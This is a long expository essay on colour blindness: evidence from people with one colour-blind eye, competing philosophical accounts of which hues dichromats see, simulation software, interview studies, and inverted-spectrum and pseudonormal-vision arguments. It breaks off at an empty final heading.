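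The maps of all three deuteranomalous participants clearly separated the two sets of paints. The normal participants' maps did not separate them, and had one consistent dimension, from yellowish to bluish, and a second that varied from person to person and was probably noise. Three people is a small sample, but each one's ratings closely followed the order the researchers had calculated from the cone pigments. The discs relied on a difference that a normal trichromat's cones hardly register, whereas hidden-digit plates camouflage the number with a distracting pattern.

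Deuteranomalous people lose some colour discriminations and gain others. If optometrists tested everyone with these discs, people with normal colour vision would fail. "Colour-deficient" therefore can't mean that deuteranomalous people make only some of the discriminations that other people make, though that description does fit a dichromat who has simply lost one of the normal pigments.

"Deficient" is still a fair description of how anomalous trichromats perform on most everyday reds and greens, provided that nobody takes it to mean that normal trichromats can see every difference that anomalous trichromats can. Deuteranomalous people usually find it harder to see small differences between reds and greens, and Bosten and colleagues had to choose paints and lighting carefully to find an advantage for them. People have suggested since at least the 1940s that anomalous trichromats can see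 through military camouflage, but the idea still had no experimental support in 2005.

The ratings also do not show that the deuteranomalous participants saw a hue unknown to everyone else. Their brains may use the difference between their two L cone types the way other brains use the difference between L and M cones, which would make one set of greens look slightly redder than the other. Normal trichromats often see differences of that kind, but not between these paints.

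## What do people with one colour-blind eye report?

Neither matching tests nor colour names can settle which hues a dichromat sees. But a very few people have one colour-blind eye and one normal or nearly normal eye. They learned the word "yellow" with an eye that sees lemons much as other people's eyes do, so they can cover that eye and say whether an orange looks yellow to the other.

Researchers have used two methods to study people with one colour-blind eye. In the naming method, the person covers the normal eye and names the colours they see with the colour-blind one. They use colour words with the usual meanings, but they may still name the colour they know or guess an object to be, rather than the colour they see. In the matching method, which doesn't require colour words, the experimenter shows a light to each eye, and the person adjusts the light shown to the normal eye until the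 two look the same.

Suppose the affected eye sees every light from 550 to 620 nanometres as the same yellow. The 620 light looks orange to the normal eye, and the 550 light looks yellowish green. Somewhere in between, perhaps at 575, is a wavelength that looks the same to both eyes, which researchers call an isochrome. The normal eye's view of that light shows which yellow the affected eye sees across the whole range.

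The match is less exact than it sounds. Capilla, Díez-Ajenjo and colleagues (2004) point out in *Corresponding-pair procedure* that in nearly all these experiments people could change the wavelength and brightness of the comparison light but not its saturation. Someone who saw a pale yellow with the affected eye could therefore choose only the pure light closest to it in hue.

### Judd's two hues

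The textbook account of what dichromats see comes largely from *Color Perceptions of Deuteranopic and Protanopic Observers* (Judd, 1948). Judd found 40 articles describing 37 people with a colour-vision defect in one eye, many of whom had defects other than protanopia or deuteranopia. He relied on ten reports about eight people, one of whom had the same defect in the centre of both eyes. He concluded that protanopes and deuteranopes see only two hues, a yellow like the one normal observers see at 575 nanometres and a blue like the one they see at 470.

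Judd cited two other kinds of evidence. The first came from normal eyes, which can hardly distinguish red from green between about 20° and 50° from the centre of gaze, so an orange spot looks less and less reddish as it moves outwards. In 1889 Carl Hess found that the yellowish and bluish lights that kept the same hue everywhere in his own eye were at 574.5 and 471 nanometres. The second was a textbook statement that people who lose red-green vision through disease see only a yellow like that of 575-nanometre light and a blue like that of 471. These numbers are so close to Hess's that they may not come from an independent measurement.

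Judd recognised that people with two colour-blind eyes could never contradict him, because they had nothing to compare their colours with. Only people with one colour-blind eye could, and he believed none of the eight had. Broackes went back to the original reports and came to a very different conclusion.

### What the original reports contain

The most famous of the eight was a 17-year-old whose right eye confused reds with greens. The ophthalmologist Arthur von Hippel examined him in 1880 and 1881, and the Swedish physiologist Frithiof Holmgren did so in 1881. Both reported that he saw two hues with that eye, but they disagreed about which. Hippel matched them to lights of 589 nanometres (a slightly orange yellow) and 450 to 460 nanometres (a violet-blue). Holmgren, who used dyed wools, called them greenish yellow and indigo-violet.

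Each man's answer was closer to what his favoured theory predicted. Hippel supported Ewald Hering, whose opponent-process theory predicted yellow and blue. Holmgren supported the three-receptor theory, which in its original form predicted that a person without the red receptor would see only green and violet. Judd explained the disagreement over yellow by noting that Hippel had used light from flames, and that the closest yellowish light to 575 nm he had tried was at 589 nm.

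Broackes found that the youth's words did not fit either conclusion neatly. When Hippel showed single spectral lights to the youth's colour-blind eye, the youth called them only yellow or blue. But when he looked at a whole spectrum, he reported "red", "yellow or green" and "blue". Hippel also tested the eye with 30 strongly coloured samples, shown one at a time and out of order. The youth called some oranges and greens yellow, but he generally used "red" and "green" for the right samples and never confused the two. With 12 paler samples, he did not notice any of the red or green tinges, yet he called a neutral grey "light green".

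These answers are harder to dismiss than a lifelong dichromat's colour names, because the youth knew from his good eye what red looks like. He could still have inferred which samples were red, perhaps because he had noticed that reds look unusually dark to his right eye. Broackes suggests that the grey he called "light green" may show the brain filling in a missing colour and getting it wrong, but one answer about one sample is very weak evidence.

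Louise Sloan and Lorraine Wollach studied the other person whom Judd counted as a dichromat in one eye. In their 1948 abstract, which Zhu reproduces, they report that the subject, using the right eye, matched both spectral red and spectral green to yellow on the anomaloscope and described coloured papers as browns, greys and blues. With that eye, the subject saw the spectrum as white from 501 to 505 nanometres, yellow at all longer wavelengths and blue at all shorter ones. The only lights that looked the same to both eyes were a yellow at 584 nanometres and a blue at 451 to 453.

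Broackes objects that Sloan and Wollach assumed the colour-blind eye sees two hues and only tried to find out which two. Their test conditions were poor for finding a weak ability to see red. The main comparison used four blue papers, three yellows or browns, three bluish greens and three purples, but no bright red or deep green. The papers were only moderately saturated, about 5° to 7° wide, and lit by a dim bluish lamp that makes colour-blind people do worse on tests.

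That criticism applies better to the papers than to the spectrum, which contains the most saturated reds and greens there are. The subject reported seeing only yellow, white and blue in it. Broackes answers that Dalton said much the same of the spectrum but described other hues elsewhere. The report is therefore evidence that the subject saw no red or green in spectral lights with that eye, but not that the subject never saw those colours with it.

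None of the other six people had been born with one fully dichromatic eye, even on Judd's own classification:

| Report | Defect, according to Judd | Hues Judd recorded | Broackes's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hering, 1890 | Near-deuteranopia from disease of the optic nerve | Yellow, blue | Acquired |
| Hess, 1890 | Near-deuteranopia from nerve injury | 575 and 471 nm | Acquired |
| Nagel, 1905 | Deuteranopia in the centre of both eyes | Yellow, blue | Nagel's article never mentions blue |
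| Hayes, 1911 | Protanomaly in one eye | Yellow, blue | The subject also saw green |
| Von Kries, 1919 | Deuteranomaly in one eye | 573 and 464–480 nm | Red and green were only slightly weaker |
| Goldschmidt, 1919 | Protanomaly after a gunshot wound | Orange or yellow, blue | Acquired |

Judd included anomalous trichromats because they make the same confusions as dichromats when lights are small, dim or brief. But a person whose affected eye still has a weak red-green signal can't show what colour experience remains when that signal is missing. Samuel Hayes had drawn the opposite conclusion from the case he reported, writing that the claim that colour-blind people see only blue and yellow "cannot be reconciled with our findings".

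Johannes von Kries's subject fits Judd's conclusion no better. Sensations of green and yellow had weakened most in the affected eye, followed by red and blue. Judd assumed that mild colour blindness weakens the hues that severe colour blindness removes. On that assumption, this case would suggest that dichromats see red and blue.

The man with a defect in the centre of both eyes, a train driver, called spectral red and yellow-green lights yellow when he looked straight at them, but on other occasions he called them red or green. The same article contains Nagel's report that he himself could recognise red in large areas. Judd did not mention this report.

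Broackes has shown that Judd greatly overstated the agreement among his sources. But Broackes goes too far in concluding that Judd's cases provide no evidence at all for his two hues, since Sloan and Wollach's subject did report seeing only yellows and blues. Byrne and Hilbert, who call Judd's position the standard reduction view, find the evidence from people with one colour-blind eye inconclusive but mostly in its favour.

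### Later cases

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, Clarence Graham and Yun Hsia studied a woman who, Broackes accepts, seems to have seen only yellow and blue with her colour-blind eye. Her reports support Judd's description of what a colour-blind eye can see, but they may not apply to protanopes or deuteranopes, because her eye did not have any recognised form of inherited dichromacy and the cause of its colour blindness is unknown.

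In 1976 Donald MacLeod and Peter Lennie reported on a person with one deuteranopic eye, whose colours were different again. The eye's two main colours were a greenish blue, like light of 473 or 474 nanometres, and a reddish yellow that most people would call orange, like light of 610 nanometres. The light that came closest to looking colourless to this eye probably looked greenish, whereas on Judd's account the colours in between should have faded from blue through white to yellow. MacLeod and Lennie therefore placed the eye's colours on a curve that ran from greenish blue through pale greens and yellow to orange.

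If MacLeod and Lennie were right, a deuteranopic eye can produce an experience of green even though it can't tell greens from certain reds. Broackes considers this good evidence against the standard account, but doubts that the curve contains everything the person could see with that eye. MacLeod and Lennie mainly used small patches of nearly pure light, so they had little chance to find out whether larger surfaces would produce more hues.

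Mathew Alpern, Kenji Kitahara and David Krantz had a subject who could compare his eyes in much more detail. Disease had damaged the retina of his left eye two years earlier and made that eye tritanopic, while his right eye was normal. They showed his left eye light from a narrow band of wavelengths and let him mix three lights shown to his right eye, so he could match saturation as well as hue and brightness. According to their 1983 abstract, also in Zhu's slides, he could match every light they tried.

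At least for this man and these lights, losing a cone signal did not introduce any new hue. If his left eye had shown him a hue he could not see with his right, no mixture would have matched it.

Two spectral lights, one nearly blue and the other mostly red, each looked the same to both eyes, but a mixture of them looked purple to the right eye and colourless to the left. Knowing two colours that an affected eye shares with a normal one may therefore not be enough to predict how it sees their mixtures. This is a reason for caution about Judd's approach, which used two hues from the one-eyed cases to estimate how about 400 coloured papers would look to a dichromat.

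The man's colour names agreed only partly with his matches. With the left eye, he called short wavelengths only blue or white, and long wavelengths mostly red or white, with some yellow. He never called a light greenish, even when the experimenters surrounded it with a coloured ring, which can tinge a light with the opposite colour. Capilla and colleagues note that 660-nanometre light looked the same to both eyes when he named its hue but not when he matched it. The choice of method can therefore change which colours researchers believe a colour-blind eye sees.

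Brightness could also affect hue. Broackes reports that a violet light of 422 nanometres and a green light of 523 nanometres lay on the same confusion line for the tritanopic eye, but at the intensities used, the green light looked a greener blue. Alpern and colleagues attributed this to the green light being brighter. They did not vary brightness on its own, so the explanation remains untested.

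### Wendy Chapman

In 2016, an ophthalmologist told the colour-vision researcher Jay Neitz about a newer case, a retired schoolteacher named Wendy Chapman who was colour-blind in one eye. UW Medicine, the University of Washington's health system, describes her case in an article that supports fundraising for its vision research. Chapman had discovered the difference between her eyes in a college zoology class, when a microscope slide looked pink to one eye and blue to the other. At first she thought someone was playing a trick on her.

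Chapman says that when she covers her normal eye, things that are usually red or green look "just gray". She says oranges look yellow, while magenta and purple look blue. This is close to the textbook account, which predicts that only some reds and greens look grey and many others look yellow. She may have been speaking loosely, or her colours may differ from those predicted.

The article describes Chapman as the first documented person to inherit red-green colour blindness in one eye and normal colour vision in the other. Hippel and others described similar cases earlier, but some of those people had a second eye that was not quite normal, and nobody could test their genes. Neitz suspects that a mutation affects how the cones in Chapman's colour-blind eye produce their pigments, and she has given him genetic samples to investigate.

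Neitz does not seem to have published his measurements in a journal. The article doesn't say whether Chapman's affected eye is protanopic or deuteranopic, which wavelengths match across her eyes, or how large the test colours were. Repeating Hippel's and Nagel's observations with her, using large, vivid red samples, would be especially useful. If those looked grey or yellow to her as well, poor viewing conditions would be a much less plausible explanation for the missing red.

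### From one colour-blind eye to two

The brain of a person with one normal eye has received signals from all three types of cone. Broackes suggests that it may adjust the signals from the colour-blind eye to reduce mismatches between the two eyes. Byrne and Hilbert add that years of signals from the colour-blind eye could also change how the brain handles signals from the normal one.

It is unclear which way having one normal eye biases the evidence. A brain that can already produce an experience of red might be more likely to produce it from a colour-blind eye, in which case failing to see red with that eye would be a strong sign that people with two such eyes don't see it either. But someone with a normal eye has little need to extract extra information from the other. A person with two colour-blind eyes might learn to use small changes in lighting or large-area cues that someone with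 only one colour-blind eye ignores.

The eye treated as normal is also often slightly abnormal. Sloan and Wollach found mild deuteranomaly in their subject's left eye, which had passed the anomaloscope test but failed others. This defect may matter less for identifying the hues than for identifying their wavelengths. The lights that matched across the two eyes, 584 and 451 to 453 nanometres, were exactly those that looked pure yellow and pure blue to the left eye. These wavelengths differ from Judd's 575 and 470, but they still suggest that this person's two hues were yellow and blue.

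Other differences are too large to explain so easily. For deuteranopic eyes, Capilla and colleagues found published estimates ranging from 450 to 476 nanometres for the blue and from 560 to 610 for the yellow. To a normal eye, light at 560 nanometres looks yellowish green and light at 610 looks orange. Capilla and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to doubtful diagnoses, since many supposed one-eyed dichromats may have been anomalous trichromats with one eye worse than the other.

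People who lose colour vision through disease in both eyes can compare what they see now with what they remember, but Byrne and Hilbert find no useful published data from such comparisons. Disease usually damages blue-yellow as well as red-green vision, affects some parts of the retina more than others, and sometimes tints everything the person sees. The change can also take weeks or months, and few people could remember the exact red of a tomato for that long.

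## Which colours do red-green colour-blind people see?

Reports from people with one colour-blind eye conflict, and their colours may differ from those of people with two such eyes. An account of what protanopes and deuteranopes see therefore also has to rely on arguments about how colour vision works. Four accounts have defenders, and they disagree about how a satsuma, a small orange fruit, looks to a dichromat:

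| Account | How a satsuma looks to a red-green dichromat |
|---|---|
| Reduction view | Yellow |
| Alien view | A hue that no trichromat has seen |
| Revised reduction view | Yellowish, but no particular yellowish hue |
| Fuller-palette view | Orange, at least in good conditions |

The dispute is about hue. Byrne and Hilbert assume throughout that dichromats see white, black and grey, and that colours vary in vividness and lightness for them as they do for everyone else.

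### The case for yellows, blues and greys

The reduction view has been the majority opinion since the 1850s. Broackes points out that supporters of the opponent-process and three-receptor theories agreed on it, at least in words. Maxwell and the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who supported the three-receptor theory, thought that people without the red receptor had sensations of green and violet but called them yellow and blue.

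The modern argument for the view starts from the opponent channels:

1. A red-green dichromat has no working red-green channel, because that channel compares L and M cones. All the dichromat's information about hue comes from the yellow-blue channel.
2. The output of the yellow-blue channel is on the yellow side, on the blue side, or balanced.
3. An output on the yellow side carries the information that the object is yellow, and an output on the blue side carries the information that it is blue. A balanced output indicates neither.
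4. The way an object looks reflects this information.
5. So everything looks yellow, blue or colourless to a red-green dichromat.

William Pole, a professor of civil engineering in London, described his own colours in almost exactly these terms. In *On Colour-Blindness* (1859), he described how he saw a printed circle of 72 hues by the French chemist Michel Chevreul. Between yellow and red he saw only a yellow that grew steadily darker, until at a certain crimson it became a colourless dark grey. He saw the violets as dark blues, which brightened into a full blue. Through the greens, the blue faded to a second grey and then yellow returned.

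He also made matches with Maxwell's colour-top, a spinning disc that blends coloured papers. Ten parts yellow and 90 parts black made a tolerable match for carmine, a deep red. Vermilion with a little white matched emerald green with a little black.

Pole wrote that while he still believed he could see red, he would have told any scientist so and supported the claim by naming red objects correctly. He thought other colour-blind people who reported seeing red were making the same mistake. That may be true of many of them, but a defender of the reduction view could use the same explanation to dismiss any report that contradicted the view.

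Not every colour-blind person describes the circle as Pole did. Byrne and Hilbert showed a copy to a colleague who was either a dichromat or a severe anomalous trichromat. He called the green at the top "reddish", was fairly confident about the red at the bottom, and thought he saw purple or mauve on the left. He said he felt he was guessing all the way round.

Even if Pole saw only two hues, his description does not show that they were yellow and blue. Lemons and satsumas had the same hue for him, and he called it yellow. Byrne and Hilbert suggest that he would naturally use that name for a hue whose best examples were lemons and bananas, whatever it looked like to him. Pole admitted that he could never know whether his sensations of yellow and blue were the same as other people's. He even wondered whether his white might be green. He wrote that someone shut up from birth in a room with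 green windows would call the light white if he heard others do so.

### How software turns the view into pictures

Many websites offer pictures of the world "as a colour-blind person sees it". *What do colour-blind people see?* (Viénot, Brettel and colleagues, 1995) introduced one influential method for making them, and *Computerized simulation of color appearance for dichromats* (Brettel, Viénot and Mollon, 1997) explained it in full. The software calculates the L, M and S responses to each point in a picture. For a protanope, it keeps M and S and replaces L, which makes no difference to somebody without L cones. It chooses the new L value so that the point will look yellow, blue or grey to a trichromat.

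Suppose the units are scaled so that any grey produces equal responses in all three types of cone, and the chosen yellow produces responses of 50, 40 and 0 (invented numbers). For colours on the yellow side of grey, the rule is then new *L* = 1.25*M* − 0.25*S*.

| Patch | Original L, M, S | New L, M, S | How the new patch looks to a trichromat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 40, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 40 | The same grey |
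| Yellow | 50, 40, 0 | 50, 40, 0 | The same yellow |
| Red | 60, 24, 12 | 27, 24, 12 | Dark greyish yellow |
| Green | 20, 24, 12 | 27, 24, 12 | The same dark greyish yellow |

A similar rule, based on a particular blue, applies to colours on the other side of grey. For a deuteranope, the software keeps the L and S cone responses and replaces the M response.

The rule for matches is based on measurements of the cones, but the hues in the picture depend on assumptions. Brettel and colleagues assumed that whatever looks grey to a trichromat looks grey to a dichromat. They took the yellow (575 nanometres) and the blue (475 nanometres) from the reports of people with one colour-blind eye. They assumed that the dichromat's yellow-blue vision is normal, although they cited evidence that dichromats are slightly worse than trichromats at detecting blue-yellow differences. The software treats each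 point separately, although a colour's appearance also depends on its size and surroundings.

Brettel and colleagues tested their pictures on one protanope and one deuteranope, using a mosaic of coloured squares. Each man could not tell the original from the version made for his own type of colour blindness, but could tell it from the other versions. The mosaic was only 8° wide and had at least six squares in a row, so no square was much wider than 1°. Dichromats have little chance to use any remaining red-green discrimination on patches that small.

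The test confirmed that the software calculated the matches correctly, but could not confirm the hues. If the software had given the red and green patches in the example an L value of 48 instead of 27, both would look reddish to a trichromat, and a protanope would still accept them as matches. Brettel and colleagues acknowledged that infinitely many other pictures would match the original equally well for a dichromat. *Understanding and Modeling Color Blindness* points out that no simulation of what dichromats see has ever been validated. The pictures are still useful to a designer who wants to know whether colour-blind readers can tell two lines on a graph apart, because that depends only on the matches.

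### Must dichromats be wrong about most colours?

The reduction view implies that dichromats often see the wrong colour. Byrne and Hilbert repeat a story from 1855 about a man who asked a lady in church whom she was mourning, because her crimson velvet bonnet looked black to him. They don't regard such errors as a problem, because trichromats also sometimes mistake a coloured thing for a grey one, and people with fewer types of cone should make the mistake more often.

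The usual method cannot assign an appearance to some violet lights, because they lie on confusion lines that do not cross any of the yellows, blues or greys a trichromat can see. Byrne and Hilbert suggest that protanopes see these lights as a blue more saturated than any that trichromats see. Even on the reduction view, dichromats may therefore see a few colours that nobody else does, though not a new hue.

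Byrne and Hilbert find it harder to explain why a satsuma should look yellow to a protanope. When a trichromat looks at a satsuma, her yellow-blue channel is also on the yellow side, yet she does not mistake the fruit for a yellow one. Losing the red-green channel should only take information away, so it is odd that it would make the protanope see the wrong colour.

On the reduction view, the errors would also be very common, because nearly every yellow or blue object would look the wrong hue. Bananas, for example, are slightly greenish when unripe and slightly reddish when ripe, but they would always look pure yellow. Most mammals are dichromats, so they would presumably make the same errors.

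How serious this error is depends on what colours are. Byrne and Hilbert note that it would not trouble the philosopher C. L. Hardin, who thinks that nothing is really coloured and that everyone's colour vision is always mistaken. It is also unclear why natural selection would have prevented the error, since an animal that sees every satsuma as yellow can still find satsumas.

### Hues that nobody else has seen

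The alien view avoids these errors by holding that dichromats see different hues altogether. When John Dalton said that his pink geranium looked sky-blue, he may have been seeing a hue for which English has no word. If a flower can have that hue and also be pink, Dalton saw the geranium correctly and was wrong only in calling it "blue".

Byrne and Hilbert illustrate the view with Hardin's remark that what a dichromat sees "is incommensurable with what we see". They also cite Hardin among those who use opponent channels to support the reduction view, so the remark may not represent his settled opinion. The philosopher Peter Hacker claims, more specifically, that red-green dichromats see rubies, emeralds and clouds all as "gred", a colour the rest of us never see. Byrne and Hilbert reply that dichromats confuse only some reds, greens and greys, and that Hacker has no reason to think all reds,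 greens and greys look the same to them.

Byrne and Hilbert then construct two better arguments for the alien view. One concerns what a person can learn by seeing a colour:

1. It is part of the nature of pure yellow that it is more like orange than like green.
2. Anyone who can see pure yellow is in a position to know everything about its nature.
3. Someone who sees only pure yellow and pure blue is not in a position to know that pure yellow is more like orange than like green.
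4. So nobody can see only pure yellow and pure blue, and dichromats with two hues must see others.

Many philosophers accept that a hue's similarities to other hues are essential to it. The claim that seeing a colour reveals its whole nature is much more doubtful. Byrne and Hilbert derive it from a thesis that Mark Johnston calls Revelation, but Johnston had in mind a wide range of experiences, including seeing yellow things next to red ones. The argument may also prove too much, because if the nature of a colour includes its relations to every other colour, similar reasoning would show that dichromats cannot even see grey.

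The other argument begins with the fact that we can tell from experience that nothing is both pure yellow and orange all over. Byrne and Hilbert explain this by supposing that seeing pure yellow involves seeing it as yellow and neither reddish nor greenish, while seeing orange involves seeing it as both reddish and yellowish. From this we can work out that the two exclude each other. But someone who had only seen pure yellow and pure blue surely could not work out from experience alone that pure yellow excludes orange. So, the argument goes, dichromats cannot be seeing only those two hues.

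Both arguments fail for the same reason. They require that the experience of pure yellow contain information about orange and that a person who sees only yellow and blue could not get that information. But if the experience contains the information, such a person could get it. If it does not, there is no reason to think that seeing pure yellow requires having seen other hues.

The alien view could still be true, because it fits a dichromat's matches as well as the reduction view does. But little evidence supports it, and some people with one colour-blind eye could match that eye's colours with their other eye, which is some evidence against the alien view.

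### Yellowish, but not any particular yellow

Byrne and Hilbert themselves solve the problem by rejecting the third step of the argument from opponent channels. If an output on the yellow side meant "this is yellow", and an output on the red side of the other channel meant "this is red", then a trichromat looking at an orange satsuma would receive the information that it is both yellow and red, when it is neither.

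The yellow-blue channel must therefore signal something less specific, that the object is yellowish. Every hue from a slightly yellowish red, through orange and yellow, to a slightly yellowish green is yellowish in this sense. The red-green channel adds how reddish or greenish the object is, so the trichromat sees a specific hue, perhaps 60% yellowish and 40% reddish. A protanope receives only the signal that the satsuma is yellowish, and is not mistaken, because the satsuma is yellowish.

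On the standard reduction view, the satsuma looks to the protanope as if it had no red or green in it, whereas on the revised view, the protanope's experience leaves open how red or green it is.

Byrne and Hilbert say that their revised reduction view could equally be called a revised alien view. Trichromats see yellowishness in every orange, lemon and lime, but always as part of a more specific hue. On this view, dichromats see yellowishness on its own, so they never see yellow or blue as trichromats do. No simulated picture could then show a trichromat what dichromats see, because any patch in it would look some specific yellow or blue to the trichromat.

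The revised view depends on the red-green channel being absent or contributing nothing. If dichromats had a working channel whose output was stuck at neutral, everything might look neither reddish nor greenish to them, as the standard reduction view holds. If the output were stuck off neutral, protanopes might see everything as yellow-green or blue-green, and deuteranopes as orange or purple.

Byrne and Hilbert give two reasons for doubting that dichromats have such a channel. The visual system tends to stop responding to signals that never change, which is why we do not see the shadows that blood vessels cast on our own retinas. Animal experiments also suggest that colour channels develop partly in response to the cones available. These are good reasons to doubt that a stuck channel affects what dichromats see, but they don't show that an experience without red-green information leaves open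 whether something is reddish, rather than presenting a plain yellow. Byrne and Hilbert conclude only that if dichromatic vision is a reduction of normal vision, the revised view is the right account of it.

### A fuller palette

Broackes thinks that yellows and blues are not the only hues open to every dichromat. In his view, some of them also see reds and greens, by using the extra cues that eye movements and changing light provide. He compares this with judging an object's weight by lifting it up and down, which takes time and several slightly different sensations.

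A computer experiment supports part of this idea. Funt and Zhu (2018) removed the M signal from colour pictures and trained a neural network to predict it from the L and S signals. The resulting pictures looked like ordinary full-colour images, so two cone signals and knowledge of how scenes usually look can be enough to produce a convincing range of colours. But the network learned from pictures that included the M signal, which a deuteranope's brain has never received.

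### Interviews with seventeen colour-blind people

In *What is it like to be colour-blind?*, Allen, Quinlan and colleagues (2021) tried to choose between these accounts by asking people to describe their experience in detail. They interviewed 17 staff and students at the University of York for about an hour each. Sixteen were men who had failed the Ishihara test for red-green colour blindness, and the other was a woman who saw almost no colours.

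The participants described a printed circle of 40 hues and a triangle of reds that faded towards white, grey and black. They also sorted small coloured papers, and had 30 seconds to name as many things as they could that looked the same colour as a sample. They then tried EnChroma glasses, whose filters the manufacturer says improve colour vision for colour-blind people. After ten minutes getting used to the glasses, they repeated most of the tasks.

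Without the glasses, most participants could identify red and green, often with some hesitation. All of them called the pure green on the circle green, and only one sorted the medium red and medium green papers into the same pile. Some said the pure red looked brown, maroon or almost black. Purple was harder, and 13 people misidentified it or reported difficulty. On average, participants named 3.8 red things and 4.1 green things in 30 seconds, compared with 6.6 and 7.7 for 20 trichromats. Eleven of the 17 named no green object they could see at the time, and instead relied on things they knew to be green.

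Several people said their experience changed as they looked. One man at first thought the red on the circle was black. Closer up, it looked claret to him, and he said he could now "only see it as red". When the interviewer moved it away, he thought it was probably a very dark brown.

With the glasses on, everyone except the woman said at least some colours looked more colourful. Skin looked pinker, leaves showed more shades of green, and bluebells that had looked pale blue became a striking purple. Twelve people saw no colours that were new to them. The other five described possible new colours, all pinks or purples, and mostly new shades of colours they already knew. Nobody reported seeing red or green for the first time, and nobody who had failed the Ishihara test passed it with the glasses.

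Allen and colleagues conclude that the interviews support what they call the common colour view, which is close to Broackes's. On this view, colour-blind people do see reds and greens, at least in favourable conditions. The glasses would then strengthen reds and greens that people could already see, which would explain why the new colours were pinks and purples. They also argue against the alien view, because blues and yellows looked the same through the glasses and the new colours seemed related to the old ones. They reject the revised reduction view because people described a change from one specific colour to another, such as light blue to purple, rather than from something vaguely bluish.

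The interviews are weak evidence about dichromats because the Ishihara test cannot distinguish them from anomalous trichromats. By the prevalence figures Allen and colleagues cite, about 12 of the 16 men would be anomalous trichromats, and the reduction view does not imply that anomalous trichromats see no red or green. Allen and colleagues reply that some participants clearly had severe colour blindness, and that an account of a few perfect dichromats would reveal little about most colour-blind people. That is a fair reply about most colour-blind people, but it does not establish what dichromats see.

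Some of the answers also fit the reduction view better than Allen and colleagues allow. One man said he recognised red because it had "more brown in it". They take this as evidence against the view because, they argue, red should look grey to him if the view is right. But brown is a dark yellow or orange, and Pole, who thought he saw no red at all, also described most reds as dark yellow. Everyone noticed the colour change across the triangle of reds, but Pole would have noticed it too, as a dark yellow fading to grey. Similarly, someone who saw only bluishness in a bluebell would probably call it "light blue", for want of a better word.

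The most useful reports describe a colour changing from black or brown to red while the person was looking at it. Broackes says his own experience can be indeterminate in this way, so that a thing looks neither reddish yellow, nor greenish yellow, nor plain yellow until he has looked for longer. But Allen and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell whether the experience itself is uncertain or the person is only unsure what to call a definite one.

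### What more data could settle

Experiments could settle much of the dispute between the reduction and fuller-palette views, because the two views disagree about how many ways a dichromat's colours can vary. Broackes proposed comparing large colour samples, and researchers could try this with people whom an anomaloscope and a gene test had shown to be dichromats. If large red and green samples differed for these people in a way that no mixture of yellow, blue, grey and lightness could reproduce, the reduction view would be false for them. The answer might vary from one dichromat to another.

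Choosing between the standard and revised reduction views would be harder, because both predict the same matches and nearly the same colour names. Brain recordings might show whether dichromats have a red-green channel stuck at neutral or no such channel. But if they have none, we would still need to explain why the absence of a signal would make an object look yellowish rather than plain yellow, which is a question about how experience represents colour.

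Behavioural data cannot rule out the alien view, because a dichromat who saw two unfamiliar hues instead of yellow and blue would make the same matches and similarity judgments. A person who had one kind of vision and then acquired the other could compare the two. But we could apply that comparison to other dichromats only by assuming that brains which process colour in similar ways produce similar experiences.

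## Could people who pass every colour test still differ in what they experience?

Colour matches don't show how the matching lights look to the person making the match, whether that person is a dichromat or a trichromat. Two people could both read every Ishihara plate, make the normal match on an anomaloscope and put all of Farnsworth's caps in order, even if a tomato looked to one of them the way a lettuce looks to the other. If that is possible, a perfect score doesn't establish that someone has normal colour experience.

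### Locke's violet and marigold

In 1689, the English philosopher John Locke imagined that a violet produced in one man's mind the appearance that a marigold produced in another's, and vice versa. Both men would have learned to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and both could sort flowers equally well. Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference, because "one Man's Mind could not pass into another Man's Body". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, which quotes the passage, notes that Locke's two men differ from birth and speak the same language. Someone whose colours switched later in life would presumably notice and report the change.

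Philosophers call this possibility an inverted spectrum and often illustrate it with red and green. Suppose Ben sees the colours that Anna sees, but with red and green exchanged. On an Ishihara plate whose number is redder than its background, Anna sees reddish dots among greenish ones and Ben sees greenish dots among reddish ones, so both can read the number. On the anomaloscope, a mixture with too much red looks too red to Anna and too green to Ben, so both reject it. They accept the same mixture because their cones respond alike.

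The D-15 test requires judgments of likeness, but Ben passes that too. Anna puts an orange cap between a red one and a yellow one because it looks a little like each. To Ben the orange cap looks yellowish green, so he puts it between the cap that looks green to him and the one that looks yellow, which are the same two caps Anna chose. Asking for colour names doesn't reveal the difference either. Ben learned the word "red" from people pointing at tomatoes, and he applies it to whatever looks the way tomatoes look to him.

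### Men who may have swapped cone pigments

Locke gave no reason to think that such people exist. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin (1996), in *Pseudonormal vision*, found a reason in the science of colour blindness. On the explanation she used, protanopes' L cones contain the M pigment, and deuteranopes' M cones contain the L pigment. If a man inherited both conditions, he would still have the usual two pigments, but all his L cones would contain the M pigment and all his M cones the L pigment.

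An example with invented numbers shows what would follow on the simple opponent-process model. The S cones respond with 10 throughout.

| | L cones | M cones | Red-green signal (L − M) | Yellow-blue signal (L + M − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato, usual pigments | 60 | 40 | +20 | +90 |
| Tomato, swapped pigments | 40 | 60 | −20 | +90 |
| Leaf, usual pigments | 45 | 55 | −10 | +90 |
| Leaf, swapped pigments | 55 | 45 | +10 | +90 |

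The man with swapped pigments gets as much information as anyone else, so he should pass every discrimination test. But a tomato gives him the kind of signal that a leaf gives other people. Vision scientists call this pseudonormal vision. Robert Boynton's 1979 textbook described it as normal colour vision with the sensations of red and green reversed, "something that would be difficult, if not impossible, to prove".

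In 1974 Piantanida estimated that about 14 men in 10,000 are pseudonormal. At that rate a country with 30 million men would have 42,000 of them, but nobody has knowingly found one. The estimate also predates the first sequencing of the pigment genes, and it should carry little weight now.

The argument also assumes that the nerve cells behind an L cone continue to process its signals as an L cone's, whatever pigment it contains. If the developing visual system instead identifies cones by how they respond, it would adjust to the swap, and the man's red-green signals would be normal. The animal experiments on colour channels that Byrne and Hilbert cite make this a real possibility.

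Many philosophers hold that it is incoherent to suppose someone could behave exactly as we do but see green where we see red. One reason is functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it leads a person to do. Nida-Rümelin replies that a philosophical theory should not, without very good reason, rule out a possibility that vision scientists take seriously. This argument does not depend on anyone actually seeing colours this way.

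### Does red depend only on the brain?

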